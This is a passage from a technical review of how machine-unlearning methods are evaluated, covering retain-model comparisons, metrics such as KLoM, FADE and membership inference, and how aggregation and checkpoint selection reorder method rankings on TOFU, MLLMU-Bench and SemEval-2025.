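When a retain model exists, as for TOFU and MUSE, researchers can rank checkpoints by their distance from it and check which less compute-intensive metrics give the same order. Unlike the tests on models with known training data, this method also covers over-unlearned checkpoints and partial forgetting. Researchers must choose which distance to measure, because two models can get the same share of questions right but differ in which ones, or give identical answers from quite different activations.

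### From single models to distributions

Training has random elements, such as the order of the examples, so each retraining run gives a slightly different model. A strict test therefore compares many unlearned models with many retain models. The 2023 NeurIPS competition on unlearning did this, as Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) describe in *Are we making progress in unlearning?* The 1,121 teams had to remove some people's photographs from a model that predicts age from a face. For each photograph, the organizers compared the outputs of 512 unlearned models with those of 512 retain models and searched for the threshold rule that best told the two groups apart. From that rule's false positive rate (FPR) and false negative rate (FNR), they estimated

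$$\hat{\varepsilon} = \max\left\{\log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FPR}}{\text{FNR}},\ \log\frac{1-\delta-\text{FNR}}{\text{FPR}}\right\}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. If the best rule does no better than a coin toss, both rates are 0.5 and $\hat{\varepsilon}$ is about 0. If both rates are 0.1, it is about 2.2. A method earned fewer points for a photograph the higher its $\hat{\varepsilon}$, and lost more if the model's accuracy fell below the retain model's.

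The order of the leading methods stayed the same under most variations of this procedure. The exception was the version that required the least compute, which the competition used and which underrated one method. A much simpler metric, the gap in average forget-set accuracy between the unlearned and the retrained model, was a poor substitute because methods with similar gaps had very different scores.

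An average can match even when the individual examples don't. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, explain why this is likely. Each forget-set example has its own correct loss, the one that a retain model would have, and a method that doesn't know these targets will overshoot on some examples and undershoot on others. Their measure, KLoM (KL divergence of margins), therefore works on one example $x$ at a time:

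$$\text{KLoM}(x) = D_{\text{KL}}\big(f_x(\text{retain models}) \,\|\, f_x(\text{unlearned models})\big)$$

Here $f_x$ is the margin, which measures how strongly a classifier favours the correct class for $x$, and $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions of margins match. KLoM also detects a failure that U-LiRA, a strong membership inference test, misses. U-LiRA checks whether an unlearned model treats forget-set examples like unseen ones. A model that guesses at random passes this test because it treats all examples alike, but it fails on KLoM because its margins differ from those of retain models, which do not guess at random.

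Training hundreds of retain models is feasible for small image classifiers. Studies of larger models usually have one to three.

### Validity checks on 234 vision-language models

Khan, Laga and Sohel (2026), in *Validity-Gated Evaluation of Multimodal Machine Unlearning*, used a single retain model per setting to test the metrics that unlearning papers usually report. They took models that answer multiple-choice questions about images, finetuned them on 1,000 questions from either MMBench or ScienceQA, and then tried to remove 100 of those questions. The retain model was finetuned in the same way on only the other 900.

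The experiments started from three pretrained models, or backbones: LLaVA-1.5-7B, BakLLaVA and a version of LLaVA built on Qwen. The six unlearning methods were gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO with an added retain term, random labelling, SalUn and FT-Retain. Random labelling trains the model on wrong options, SalUn does the same but changes only the weights that matter most for the forget set, and FT-Retain continues training on the retain set. With three learning rates and up to three random seeds, this produced 234 checkpoints.

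Before comparing any of them, Khan and colleagues applied three checks:

- Conditioning: the original model must beat the retain model by at least 15 percentage points on the forget set, the two must be within 3 points of each other on the retain set, and no question may appear in both sets.
- Measurement: the scoring rule must give correct answers clearly higher scores than wrong ones.
- Execution: the training code must do what the researchers intended.

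Each check found a problem. MMBench has 4,377 rows but only 1,175 unique questions, because it repeats each question with the options reordered. A random split of the rows puts a copy of about half the forget questions into the retain set, so the model keeps training on questions it is supposed to forget. Khan and colleagues removed the duplicates before their main study.

MLLMU-Bench failed the conditioning check. The original model answered 18.9% of its forget questions correctly and the retain model 6.2%, a gap of 12.7 points, which is below the cut-off of 15. The cut-off is a judgement call, and MLLMU-Bench would have passed at 12. But a gap this small makes methods hard to rank, because differences within it are about as large as the sampling error on 100 questions. Chen and colleagues used the same benchmark to compare metrics for image-and-text models, and their original model had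 also barely learned the facts. Both results are a good reason to distrust rankings from MLLMU-Bench unless the original model has clearly memorized the forget set.

The scoring problem came from a lenient rule that accepts an answer if the correct letter appears anywhere in it. When the prompt left out the options, as some evaluation code does, an untrained model scored 0.87 for the correct letter and 0.84 for a wrong one. On properly trained models, the gap between the original and retain models was 0.18 for both benchmarks, but this rule reduced it to −0.01 for ScienceQA and 0.04 for MMBench. A researcher who relied on the rule would have concluded that the models never learned the questions. Even with the options shown, one NPO model scored 0.90 instead of 0.67 because it answered with several letters at once.

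For the execution check, Khan and colleagues put known coding errors back into a working pipeline. The correct code raised accuracy on the forget questions by 31 points beyond any general improvement. Training for only one epoch reduced that gain to 2 points, and computing the loss over the prompt and image as well as the answer reduced it to −4. Both runs finished without an error message. Two other suspected errors made no difference.

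### Forget accuracy and distance from the retain model

Khan and colleagues define a checkpoint's distance from the retain model as

$$D = |\text{FA}_u - \text{FA}_r| + |\text{RA}_u - \text{RA}_r|$$

where FA and RA are accuracy on the forget and retain questions, and $u$ and $r$ stand for the unlearned and the retain model. The retain models answered 77% to 85% of the forget questions correctly without training on them. The target for forget accuracy is thus near the top of the scale, and a method can easily go past it.

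They call a checkpoint healthy if its retain accuracy is at least 0.70 and collapsed if it is lower, which gives 170 healthy checkpoints and 64 collapsed ones. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with $D$, pooled over the five combinations of backbone and benchmark. Researchers normally treat lower values of all four metrics as better, so a useful metric should correlate positively with $D$.

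| Metric | All 234 checkpoints | 170 healthy checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Forget accuracy | −0.51 | 0.47 |
| Membership advantage | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Activation distance from the retain model | 0.58 | −0.07 |
| Divergence from the retain model's predictions | 0.36 | −0.19 |

Among healthy checkpoints, lower forget accuracy generally means a smaller distance from the retain model. Among collapsed checkpoints, the relationship reverses almost completely, with correlations between −0.88 and −0.99. Whether checkpoints collapse depends largely on the learning rate. For LLaVA on MMBench, the rankings of the six methods by forget accuracy and by $D$ have a Kendall's tau of 0.87 at the lowest learning rate and −1.00 at the highest.

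Much of this follows from how $D$ is defined, because the less-is-better and closeness rules always disagree once forget accuracy is below the retain model's. Khan and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the two distances that don't use forget accuracy. Lower forget accuracy went with larger activation distance in all five settings, and also with larger divergence in predictions. Among healthy checkpoints, these correlations stayed negative, at −0.57 and −0.66, unlike the correlation with $D$.

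Membership advantage measures how far an attacker's accuracy at telling forget questions from unseen ones departs from chance. Its correlation with $D$ is −0.14, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.06, so it gives no reliable information about closeness to the retain model. On MMBench with BakLLaVA, the retain model had an advantage of 0.19 and the original model 0.01. If a lower advantage is taken to mean more forgetting, the original model appears to have forgotten more than a model that never saw the questions. These results come from one simple attack based on the model's confidence, and a stronger attack tailored to each example might do better.

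The right-hand column of the table matters more for ranking methods because it excludes collapsed models, which nobody would deploy. In that column, only forget accuracy tracks $D$, and it is part of the formula for $D$. Activation distance, which looked like the best independent metric over all checkpoints, was mainly separating healthy models from collapsed ones. Its correlation with $D$ among healthy checkpoints is −0.07, so the two measures rank these checkpoints in unrelated orders, even though both are reasonable distances from the same retain model.

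### Closer in scores, farther in activations

Every checkpoint starts as the original model, which is already some distance from the retain model, so a method that increases this distance does worse than leaving the model unchanged. On $D$, 132 of the 170 healthy checkpoints ended closer to the retain model than the original was. Measured by activations, 159 of the 170 ended farther away, and none of the other 11 came more than 2.2% closer.

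The second count is good evidence that the methods don't reverse the changes made by training on the forget set, but it doesn't show that the forgotten answers are still in the model. Suppose the original model's activations lie at distance 1 from the retain model's, and unlearning moves them by 0.75 in an unrelated, perpendicular direction. By Pythagoras, the new distance is $\sqrt{1 + 0.75^2} = 1.25$, or 25% farther. This is within the range of typical increases that Khan and colleagues report (13% to 31%, depending on the setting).

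A separate experiment tests that more directly. Under ordinary finetuning, LLaVA and BakLLaVA had mostly memorized particular questions with their options in a particular order, so Khan and colleagues retrained LLaVA on several orders of each question to make it learn the content. They then had the model unlearn the questions and looked at those it now got wrong. On ScienceQA, unlearned models answered 25% of these correctly in all the other orders, against 6% for the retain model. On MMBench the figures were 9% and 7%, a negligible difference. Forget accuracy can therefore miss knowledge that a model still shows when the options are reordered, though the evidence comes from one backbone, one seed and one of two benchmarks.

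Other work in 2026 builds a comparison with the untouched model into the metric. *RULER* (2026) compares each record's similarity to the retain model before and after unlearning. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026) takes the untouched model's distance and subtracts the method's distance, so a method that increases the distance gets a negative score.

### Internal similarity in image classifiers

Kim, Cha and Kim (2025), in *Are We Truly Forgetting?*, compared output scores with internal ones on a larger image task. They used nine unlearning methods to remove 100 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes from a classifier. Their output score is the product of four terms, each of which falls as the unlearned model's accuracy moves further from the retain model's. Their internal score multiplies CKA similarity to the retain model by a term for how well the unlearned model's features classify images from three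 other datasets. Both scores equal 1 for a perfect match with the retain model.

The first row of the table shows the results of applying their formulas to their published figures for the original model, with nothing removed. DUCK and SCAR move forget-set features towards the wrong classes, while CU pushes them away from retain-set features. SCRUB trains a copy of the model to imitate the original only on the retain set. Pseudo-labelling trains the model to assign each forgotten image to the most probable remaining class.

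| Model | Output score | Internal score |
|---|---|---|
| Original (no unlearning) | 0.05 | 0.81 |
| DUCK | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CU | 0.92 | 0.78 |
| SCAR | 0.87 | 0.64 |
| SCRUB | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Finetuning on the retain set | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SalUn | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Random labelling | 0.12 | 0.04 |

Kim and colleagues stress that the order of the methods depends on which kind of score is used. The two orders still correlate at 0.89 over all nine methods, but the last three methods in the table ruined the classifier and so come last on both scores. Over the other six, the correlation drops to 0.66, which could be due to chance.

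They also found that all nine methods left the model more similar to the original than to the retain model. This test is demanding because the methods start from the original. A fairer test is whether unlearning made the model more similar to the retain model than the original was. Only DUCK and pseudo-labelling passed this test, and these two also had the best output scores. The other seven made the model less similar to the retain model, which is consistent with what Khan and colleagues saw in vision-language models.

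The likely reason is that a classifier can stop predicting a class when only its last layer changes. When Kim and colleagues applied unlearning to only that layer, they got features and output scores close to those from unlearning the whole network. They then made the task harder by removing the ImageNet classes most similar to those in the test datasets, so that no related class could preserve the same features. As they increased the number of removed classes from 100 to 300, the output scores of DUCK and pseudo-labelling hardly changed, but their internal scores fell.

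Membership inference was again uninformative. The attacker classified 98% of the forgotten images as unseen after gradient ascent and 99% after pseudo-labelling, although gradient ascent had reduced accuracy on the remaining classes from 80% to 11%.

### FADE and the distribution of outputs

Classifiers have a fixed list of possible answers, whereas a language model can produce any text. In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho and colleagues propose FADE (functional alignment for distributional equivalence), which compares everything that the two models might say in reply to a prompt $c$:

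$$\text{FADE} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_r}\left[\log\frac{p_r(x \mid c)}{p_u(x \mid c)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_u}\left[\log\frac{p_u(x \mid c)}{p_r(x \mid c)}\right]$$

The first term is large if the unlearned model $p_u$ assigns low probability to the retain model's answers, and the second is large if the retain model $p_r$ assigns low probability to the unlearned model's answers. Cho and colleagues estimate each average from 100 sampled answers per question. Retain models trained with different random seeds don't score exactly 0 against each other, so Cho and colleagues use the score between such models as the realistic target.

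None of the five methods tested on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B got down to the target. NPO and DPO (which trains on refusals here) levelled off far above it, while gradient ascent and GradDiff moved further away as unlearning continued. But on the 10% task, IHL, which replaces gradient ascent's unbounded loss with a bounded one, achieved near-optimal forget quality and good utility.

One question from that task shows how both results can be true. When asked for the profession of an invented author's father, retain models guess professions such as dermatologist, videographer or accountant, while IHL's model replies "the the the". Forget quality can't detect this because it is computed only from the relative probabilities of fixed answers, which may resemble the retain model's even if the unlearned model would never give any of those answers.

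The paper's example of gradient ascent on the 1% task is weaker. Forget quality (as a logarithm, with 0 as the best value) rose from −20.73 to −5.03, although the model still recited the original answers word for word. Cho and colleagues treat the rise as a false sign of success. But −5.03 still corresponds to a value far below the 0.05 threshold, so forget quality correctly indicated a failure, though a milder one than before. With the original answers as reference instead of paraphrases, the value was −31.05. The paper says that these are base-10 logarithms, but that can't be right, because the lowest possible base-10 value for 40 questions is about −22.7. They may be natural logarithms.

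Cho and colleagues also tested image generators that had to unlearn the style of Monet, Picasso or Van Gogh. The usual metric for this task is unlearn accuracy, the share of generated images that a separate classifier does not assign to that style. The table averages their results over the three styles.

| Model | Unlearn accuracy (higher = better) | FADE (lower = closer to the retain model) |
|---|---|---|
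| Second retain model | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| Original | 0.00 | 92.9 |
| SHS | 0.87 | 169.0 |
| ESD | 1.00 | 188.9 |
| SalUn | 0.63 | 214.9 |
| EDiff | 0.99 | 334.7 |

For every style, all four methods produced models farther from the retain model than the original model was. When prompted for a Van Gogh, retain models generate images in a consistent but wrong style, while ESD and EDiff generate images with no particular style, which would let an observer infer what the developer had removed. Kendall's tau between the methods' ranking by unlearn accuracy and their ranking by closeness to the retain model is 0, so unlearn accuracy does not help predict here which method comes closest.

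FADE is better at showing that a method has failed to match the retain model than at ranking methods that all fail badly. Its logarithms have no upper limit, so extremely small probabilities can dominate the score. In the question about the father's profession, the retain model's most likely answer had a negative log-likelihood of 25 under NPO's model and 1,856 under gradient ascent's. Neither model would produce that answer in practice, but gradient ascent's scores far worse on FADE. FADE also penalizes polite refusals, because retain models rarely give them, even where a developer would prefer a refusal to a made-up answer.

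### Objections to the retain model as a standard

A retain model depends on how its developers trained it. Georgiev and colleagues call the choice of reference "somewhat arbitrary" because any useful model that never depended on the forget set could serve as the reference, even one trained with a different recipe. Llama-2-7B before any TOFU finetuning is such a model, but it failed TOFU's forget quality test. Khan and colleagues also decline to call their retain model a gold standard.

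The same training recipe can produce different retain models. In Cho and colleagues' example, three of them gave "a dietitian" negative log-likelihoods of 3.4, 7.2 and 10.6, so the first assigned that answer more than a thousand times the probability that the third did. *AI Engram* (2026) uses the similarity between retain models with different seeds as a realistic ceiling, much as Cho and colleagues do. *RULER* instead gives the original and the retain model the same starting weights. Unlearning results also vary with the model they start from, and *On the importance of multiple training seeds for evaluating machine unlearning* (2025) criticizes the common practice of starting every run from a single trained model. Khan and colleagues also did this, varying the seed only for the unlearning step, so their counts of 132 and 159 might change with another original or retain model.

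Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, raise a deeper problem. Developers train language models in stages, and two models that went through the same stages in a different order have different weights. Let $\Delta_0$ be that difference in a linear model. If both models then unlearn by gradient ascent on the forget set $X$, which has $k$ examples, with step size $\eta$, the difference after $t$ steps is

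$$\Delta_t = \left(I + \tfrac{2\eta}{k} X^\top X\right)^t \Delta_0$$

Any part of the difference between the two models that lies in the directions of the forget-set data grows at every step. Their predictions eventually move apart exponentially, so they cannot both match the same retain model.

The experiments show a similar divergence in real language models. Yu and colleagues finetuned five models on four datasets and changed only the forget set's position in the training order. The forget set consisted of refusals to unsafe questions. The other three datasets stayed in the same order, so all four versions of each model have the same retain model. The table shows how much unlearning lowered the log-probability of the refusals in Llama-3.2-1B.

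| Position of the forget set in training | Gradient ascent | NPO | SimNPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 7.89 | 1.93 | 1.05 |
| Second | 5.34 | 0.66 | 1.47 |
| Third | 6.35 | 1.22 | 1.47 |
| Last | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

NPO forgets more than SimNPO if the model learned the forget set first, and less otherwise. Gradient ascent ranks first unless the forget set came last. In benchmarks such as TOFU, unlearning always starts right after the model learns the forget set, which corresponds to the last row, where forgetting was slowest. A ranking from TOFU may therefore not hold for data that a model learned several stages earlier.

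Yu and colleagues conclude that matching the retain model is an ill-posed goal for methods that use only the forget set. Their argument doesn't cover methods that also train on the retain set, including many in the benchmark comparisons. It also bears more on what forget-set-only methods can achieve than on whether the retain model is the right standard. If a method's success depends on training history it has no access to, an evaluator would discover this by comparing the unlearned model with a retain model.

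Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, defend the standard. They propose reserving "unlearning" for removing the influence of a specified dataset, and using words such as "suppression" for everything else. Their best example is a model trained without permission on another model's mathematical reasoning. It could refuse every question in that dataset and still have the improved mathematical ability. A low forget score would not show this, but a comparison with a model that never trained on the data would.

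They also consider the objection that a retain model may behave in ways nobody wants, such as giving made-up answers or having learned the forgotten fact from another document. They reply that this is what removing a dataset means, and that a developer who wants the model not to answer has a different goal and should test for that. The reply is sound for deletion requests under privacy or copyright law, but it leaves users of WMDP without a standard, because WMDP doesn't measure unlearning by this definition.

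Retraining a model without something it learned in pretraining takes a lot of computation, and there may also be no defined dataset to leave out. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a fact or an ability may come from records that nobody can identify. Where the dataset is known but retraining is infeasible, Yoon and colleagues suggest using a substitute, such as a smaller model trained with and without the data or the last checkpoint from before the data was introduced, and stating which one was used. They don't test whether these substitutes would rank methods the same way a true retain model does, though this would be easy to check on TOFU.

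Kim and colleagues propose a substitute that takes less compute, which is to compare the unlearned model with the original and treat lower similarity as a sign of more unlearning. Their own results count against it, because the models least similar to the original came from gradient ascent, random labelling and SalUn, the three methods that destroyed the classifier.

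## How weighting and checkpoint choice reorder the methods

Benchmarks report several scores for each method, but ranking the methods requires a single score for each. An aggregation rule combines the scores, and a selection rule decides which checkpoint represents a method that researchers ran with many settings. Changing either rule can reverse a ranking, even when nobody disputes the individual scores.

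### Eight methods with and without privacy

The clearest example is the comparison of eight methods that Dorna and colleagues ran on TOFU with Llama-3.2-1B. They combine the memorization score $M$ (higher means more forgetting), the privacy score $P$ (built from four membership inference scores) and a utility score $U$. Each of the three is itself a harmonic mean. Utility combines TOFU's model utility with a fluency score from a classifier that detects gibberish, scaled so that the original model gets 1. The overall score is

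$$H = \frac{3}{1/M + 1/P + 1/U}$$

An appendix gives a second ranking of the same checkpoints that leaves out privacy, so the formula becomes $2/(1/M + 1/U)$.

| Method | Memorization | Privacy | Utility | Score with privacy | Score without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 (1st) | 0.49 (6th) |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 (2nd) | 0.53 (5th) |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 (3rd) | 0.40 (7th) |
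| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.76 (2nd) |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.14 (8th) |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 (tied 4th) | 0.69 (4th) |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 (7th) | 0.71 (3rd) |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 (8th) | 0.87 (1st) |

For SimNPO, the three reciprocals are 3.1, 1.6 and 1.0, which add up to 5.7, so its score is 3/5.7 = 0.53. For GradDiff, they are 1.0, about 330 and 1.3, so privacy alone determines the result. Without privacy, GradDiff's reciprocals add up to 2.3 and its score is 2/2.3 = 0.87.

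The two rankings have a Spearman correlation of −0.63, with tied methods given their average rank. Of the 25 pairs of methods that are not tied in the first ranking, 19 reverse in the second. Both rankings use the same checkpoints and measurements, so the difference in formula accounts for every reversal. Chance is therefore not much of a concern, although with only eight methods the correlation would need a magnitude of 0.74 to rule it out.

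The retain model is a useful check on the second formula. Its memorization score of 0.31 and utility of 0.99 give $2/(1/0.31 + 1/0.99) = 0.47$, which is lower than six of the eight methods. The appendix instead gives 0.58, which no rounding of the two inputs could produce. That is the retain model's score in the first ranking, and it was probably copied by mistake. Even at 0.58, the retain model would rank below four methods. A ranking that puts the retain model seventh rewards over-unlearning, which Dorna and colleagues give as the reason for GradDiff's lead.

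### Harmonic and arithmetic means

Although the harmonic mean's formula weights its inputs equally, the result is most sensitive to the lowest one. For $n$ scores with harmonic mean $H$, a small increase in score $s_i$ raises $H$ by $(H/s_i)^2/n$ times as much. For NPO, a small gain in privacy raises $H$ about 75 times as much as an equal gain in memorization. $H$ also can't exceed $n$ times the lowest score. AltPO, NPO and IdkDPO all have a privacy score of 0.06, so even perfect memorization and utility scores would raise their harmonic means only to 0.16. Their order in the first ranking means little, because rounding in the privacy score could change it.

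Nesting harmonic means strengthens this effect. If three of the four membership inference scores are 0.9 and the fourth is 0.001, the privacy score is 0.004, about the same as GradDiff's. A single attack can therefore put a method last.

An arithmetic mean lets a strong score make up for a weak one. With the same three scores, SimNPO stays first at 0.65, but GradDiff moves from last place to second at 0.59 and UNDIAL drops from third to seventh. The correlation between the harmonic and arithmetic rankings is only 0.12, although both use identical scores and nominally equal weights.

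Dorna and colleagues say that they follow the ranking procedure of a 2025 competition, but the competition used an arithmetic mean for the last step. Ramakrishna, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SemEval-2025 Task 4*, describe how 24 teams submitted unlearning code, which the organizers ran on hidden forget and retain sets. They ran the code themselves because a team that had the hidden data could simply have retrained the model on the retain set. The final score is the average of three parts:

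- The task aggregate is the harmonic mean of 12 scores. These come from two tests (completing a document and answering questions about it) on three kinds of text, for both the forget and the retain set.
- The membership inference score is $1 - 2\,|\text{AUC} - 0.5|$, which is 1 when the attacker is guessing.
- Utility is accuracy on MMLU.

The organizers also disqualified any 7B model whose MMLU accuracy fell below 0.371, which is 75% of the original model's, and this cut-off decided the winner. The table gives the results for the 7B model and adds a harmonic mean of the three parts for comparison.

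| Team | Task aggregate | Membership inference | MMLU | Official score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 (disqualified) | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| AILS-NTUA | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
| YNU | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |

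SHA256 had the highest average, but its model had lost much of its general ability. The team's paper, *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), reports a 46% fall in MMLU. A harmonic mean would have kept SHA256 out of first place even without a cut-off. It would also have moved ZJUKLAB from second to fourth among the five ranked teams.

ZJUKLAB's low membership inference score, 0.048, is hard to interpret because it corresponds to an AUC of either 0.976 or 0.024, one of which indicates under-unlearning and the other over-unlearning. Ramakrishna and colleagues take the score as a sign of under-unlearning, meaning that the information was not completely removed. The team, which finished second, argues in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) that membership inference and ROUGE scores are not enough to establish successful unlearning.

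Applying the competition's full procedure to the TOFU results would change more than GradDiff's position. RMU, second in the published ranking, keeps only 61% of the original model's utility and would fail a 75% cut-off. GradDiff keeps 79% and would pass. (The competition applied its cut-off to MMLU, so this is only an analogy.)

### Normalizing by the best method

Researchers often normalize scores on different scales before averaging them. Dorna and colleagues divide utility by the original model's utility, which is a fixed reference. Another option is to divide each score by the best method's score on that metric, so that the best method gets 1. This gives more weight to metrics on which all the methods do poorly. In the TOFU comparison, the best privacy score is 0.63 and the best memorization score is 0.97, so this normalization scales privacy scores up more. Under an arithmetic mean,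 GradDiff then drops from second to fourth, behind RMU and UNDIAL.

The drawback is that the order of two methods can depend on a third. With all eight methods, UNDIAL finishes ahead of AltPO, 0.61 to 0.56. Without GradDiff, AltPO's 0.63 becomes the best memorization score, and AltPO moves ahead of UNDIAL, 0.68 to 0.66. A paper that normalizes this way could change the order of its leading methods by adding or dropping a weak baseline.

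### The arithmetic mean on image-and-text models

Chen and colleagues compare ten methods on MLLMU-Bench by the arithmetic mean of three scores: forget quality (here a composite of forgetting metrics, not TOFU's p-value), model utility, and robustness to attacks and quantization. GradDiff ties for first at 0.647 with MIP-Editor, which edits the neurons that matter most for the forget set. GradDiff forgets more but keeps less utility than MIP-Editor.

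A harmonic mean breaks the tie, keeping MIP-Editor first with 0.61 and moving GradDiff down to fifth with 0.59. MANU, which prunes neurons, rises from seventh to third. The two rankings correlate at 0.79 over all ten methods, but much of that correlation comes from three methods that do badly under both formulas. Among the top seven under the arithmetic mean, the correlation is 0.40.

Gradient ascent has the highest robustness score of the ten methods (0.88) but a utility of only 0.07, so its robustness probably results from collapse. Its overall score is still 0.57 with the arithmetic mean, compared with 0.17 with the harmonic mean.

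The bigger problem is that the methods' scores are so close. The original model scores 0.622, higher than three of the ten methods and only 0.025 below the top scorers. Chen and colleagues warn that their ranking depends on the aggregation rule and should be read alongside the separate scores. The separate scores are more informative than the ranking when the gaps are this small.

### Which checkpoint represents a method

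Lee, Kim and Jo ranked the same eight methods on TOFU with the same base model. They also took the harmonic mean of memorization, privacy and utility, and they reached a very different order:

| Method | Rank in Dorna and colleagues | Rank in Lee, Kim and Jo | Score in Lee, Kim and Jo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltPO | tied 4th | 1st | 0.784 |
| NPO | tied 4th | 2nd | 0.752 |
| SimNPO | 1st | 3rd | 0.733 |
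| IdkDPO | 7th | 4th | 0.720 |
| GradDiff | 8th | 5th | 0.686 |
| RMU | 2nd | 6th | 0.631 |
| UNDIAL | 3rd | 7th | 0.088 |
| IdkNLL | tied 4th | 8th | 0.000 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.07. Strangely, the ranking from Lee, Kim and Jo includes privacy but agrees better (0.62) with the ranking from Dorna and colleagues that excludes it.

The appendices suggest that the checkpoint selection rule explains the difference in rankings. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, and added privacy only for the final ranking. This rule favours over-unlearned checkpoints, which then get lower privacy scores. Lee, Kim and Jo chose checkpoints by the full score, including privacy. Six of their eight methods had privacy scores between 0.71 and 0.95, so the ranking depended more on memorization and utility.

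If this were the whole explanation, the two teams would have picked different checkpoints from similar sets. This can be tested with the published numbers, because removing privacy from the scores that Lee, Kim and Jo report leaves the harmonic mean of memorization and utility, the same quantity that Dorna and colleagues maximized.

| Method | Memorization and utility, Dorna | Memorization and utility, Lee, Kim and Jo | Privacy, Dorna | Privacy, Lee, Kim and Jo |
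|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.87 | 0.64 | 0.003 | 0.79 |
| AltPO | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.95 |
| IdkDPO | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| NPO | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.88 |
| RMU | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| SimNPO | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| UNDIAL | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.09 |

(IdkNLL is missing because its overall score of zero hides the other two.)

GradDiff fits the explanation well, since selecting for privacy greatly improved its privacy but lowered its memorization and utility scores a lot. AltPO, IdkDPO and NPO also fit, although they gained a great deal of privacy with almost no loss in the other scores. RMU and SimNPO do not fit. Dorna and colleagues had already picked the checkpoint with the highest value in the first column, so choosing another from the same set could not raise that value, yet SimNPO's rises from 0.49 to 0.70. A better-matched selection rule also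 couldn't cause UNDIAL's results, which are worse on both counts in the later study.

The two teams must therefore have had different checkpoints or computed the scores differently. Their search grids differed. Dorna and colleagues tried three strengths of UNDIAL's adjustment and three sizes of RMU's random vector, while Lee, Kim and Jo fixed both and varied the number of epochs. If UNDIAL works well only at a strength that Lee, Kim and Jo did not try, that would explain its fall from third to seventh. The teams' code may also have differed, since their values for exact memorization disagreed in the meta-evaluation.

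SimNPO's first place looks partly accidental. Its memorization score of 0.32 is almost the same as the retain model's 0.31, which is why its privacy is good. But matching the retain model's score was not a selection criterion. If the search had found a SimNPO checkpoint that forgot more at the same utility, the rule would have selected it, and SimNPO's privacy might have fallen to NPO's level.

One could measure the effect of the selection rule directly by reselecting Lee, Kim and Jo's checkpoints from their published scores, using only memorization and utility.

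### Adding an internal score

Lee, Kim and Jo then included their own internal metric, UDS, in the privacy score by taking its harmonic mean with the membership inference result. NPO fell from 0.752 to 0.710 and SimNPO only from 0.733 to 0.722, so they swapped second and third place. NPO's checkpoint had a UDS of 0.619, compared with 0.739 for SimNPO, which suggests that more of the forgotten knowledge could still be recovered from NPO's activations.

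However, Lee, Kim and Jo had chosen both checkpoints without UDS. When they repeated the selection with UDS included, NPO's best checkpoint was one trained at a higher learning rate, and its UDS was 0.199 higher. The new ranking does not use that checkpoint. If it did, NPO might have kept second place. They describe the swap in rank as a difference between configurations, not as proof that SimNPO is the better algorithm.

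UNDIAL has the highest UDS of the eight methods, at 0.871, but the second-lowest membership inference score. Ranking the methods by UDS alone would move it from seventh to first.

### When every method gets the same settings

Some comparisons avoid selection by running every method with one shared configuration, which favours whichever method suits that configuration. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that five of eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models had used a shared configuration. Their own benchmark, GEMMU, tests the removal of real concepts that models learned in pretraining, such as people, landmarks and car brands.

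One experiment compared RMU with KL Min, which combines gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's predictions on the retain set. The score was average performance on held-out retain questions minus average performance on held-out forget questions, with LLaVA-1.5-7B as the base model. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, RMU won clearly and KL Min had almost no effect. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, KL Min won by a wide margin. KL Min also won after a separate search for each method, scoring about 34 points to RMU's 18. Testing only the lower shared rate would not have revealed that KL Min could outperform RMU.

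The competition organizers saw a related problem in their baselines, which over-unlearned the 7B model and under-unlearned the 1B model when all runs used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and 10 epochs.

When each method is tuned separately, the methods need similar numbers of trials, because a method with more settings to try has more chances of a lucky result. Dorna and colleagues allow 27 trials per method, but the settings they list make only 20 combinations for GradDiff and IdkNLL and 24 for SimNPO, a small shortfall.

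Chew and colleagues handled selection more consistently than the other teams. They used the same formula to choose checkpoints and to rank methods, applying it to training questions for the choice and to held-out questions for the ranking. Chen and colleagues chose checkpoints by forget quality and utility, on the same questions used for the ranking, and left robustness out of the choice. The TOFU comparison has the same mismatch between selection and ranking, except that it left out privacy instead of robustness.

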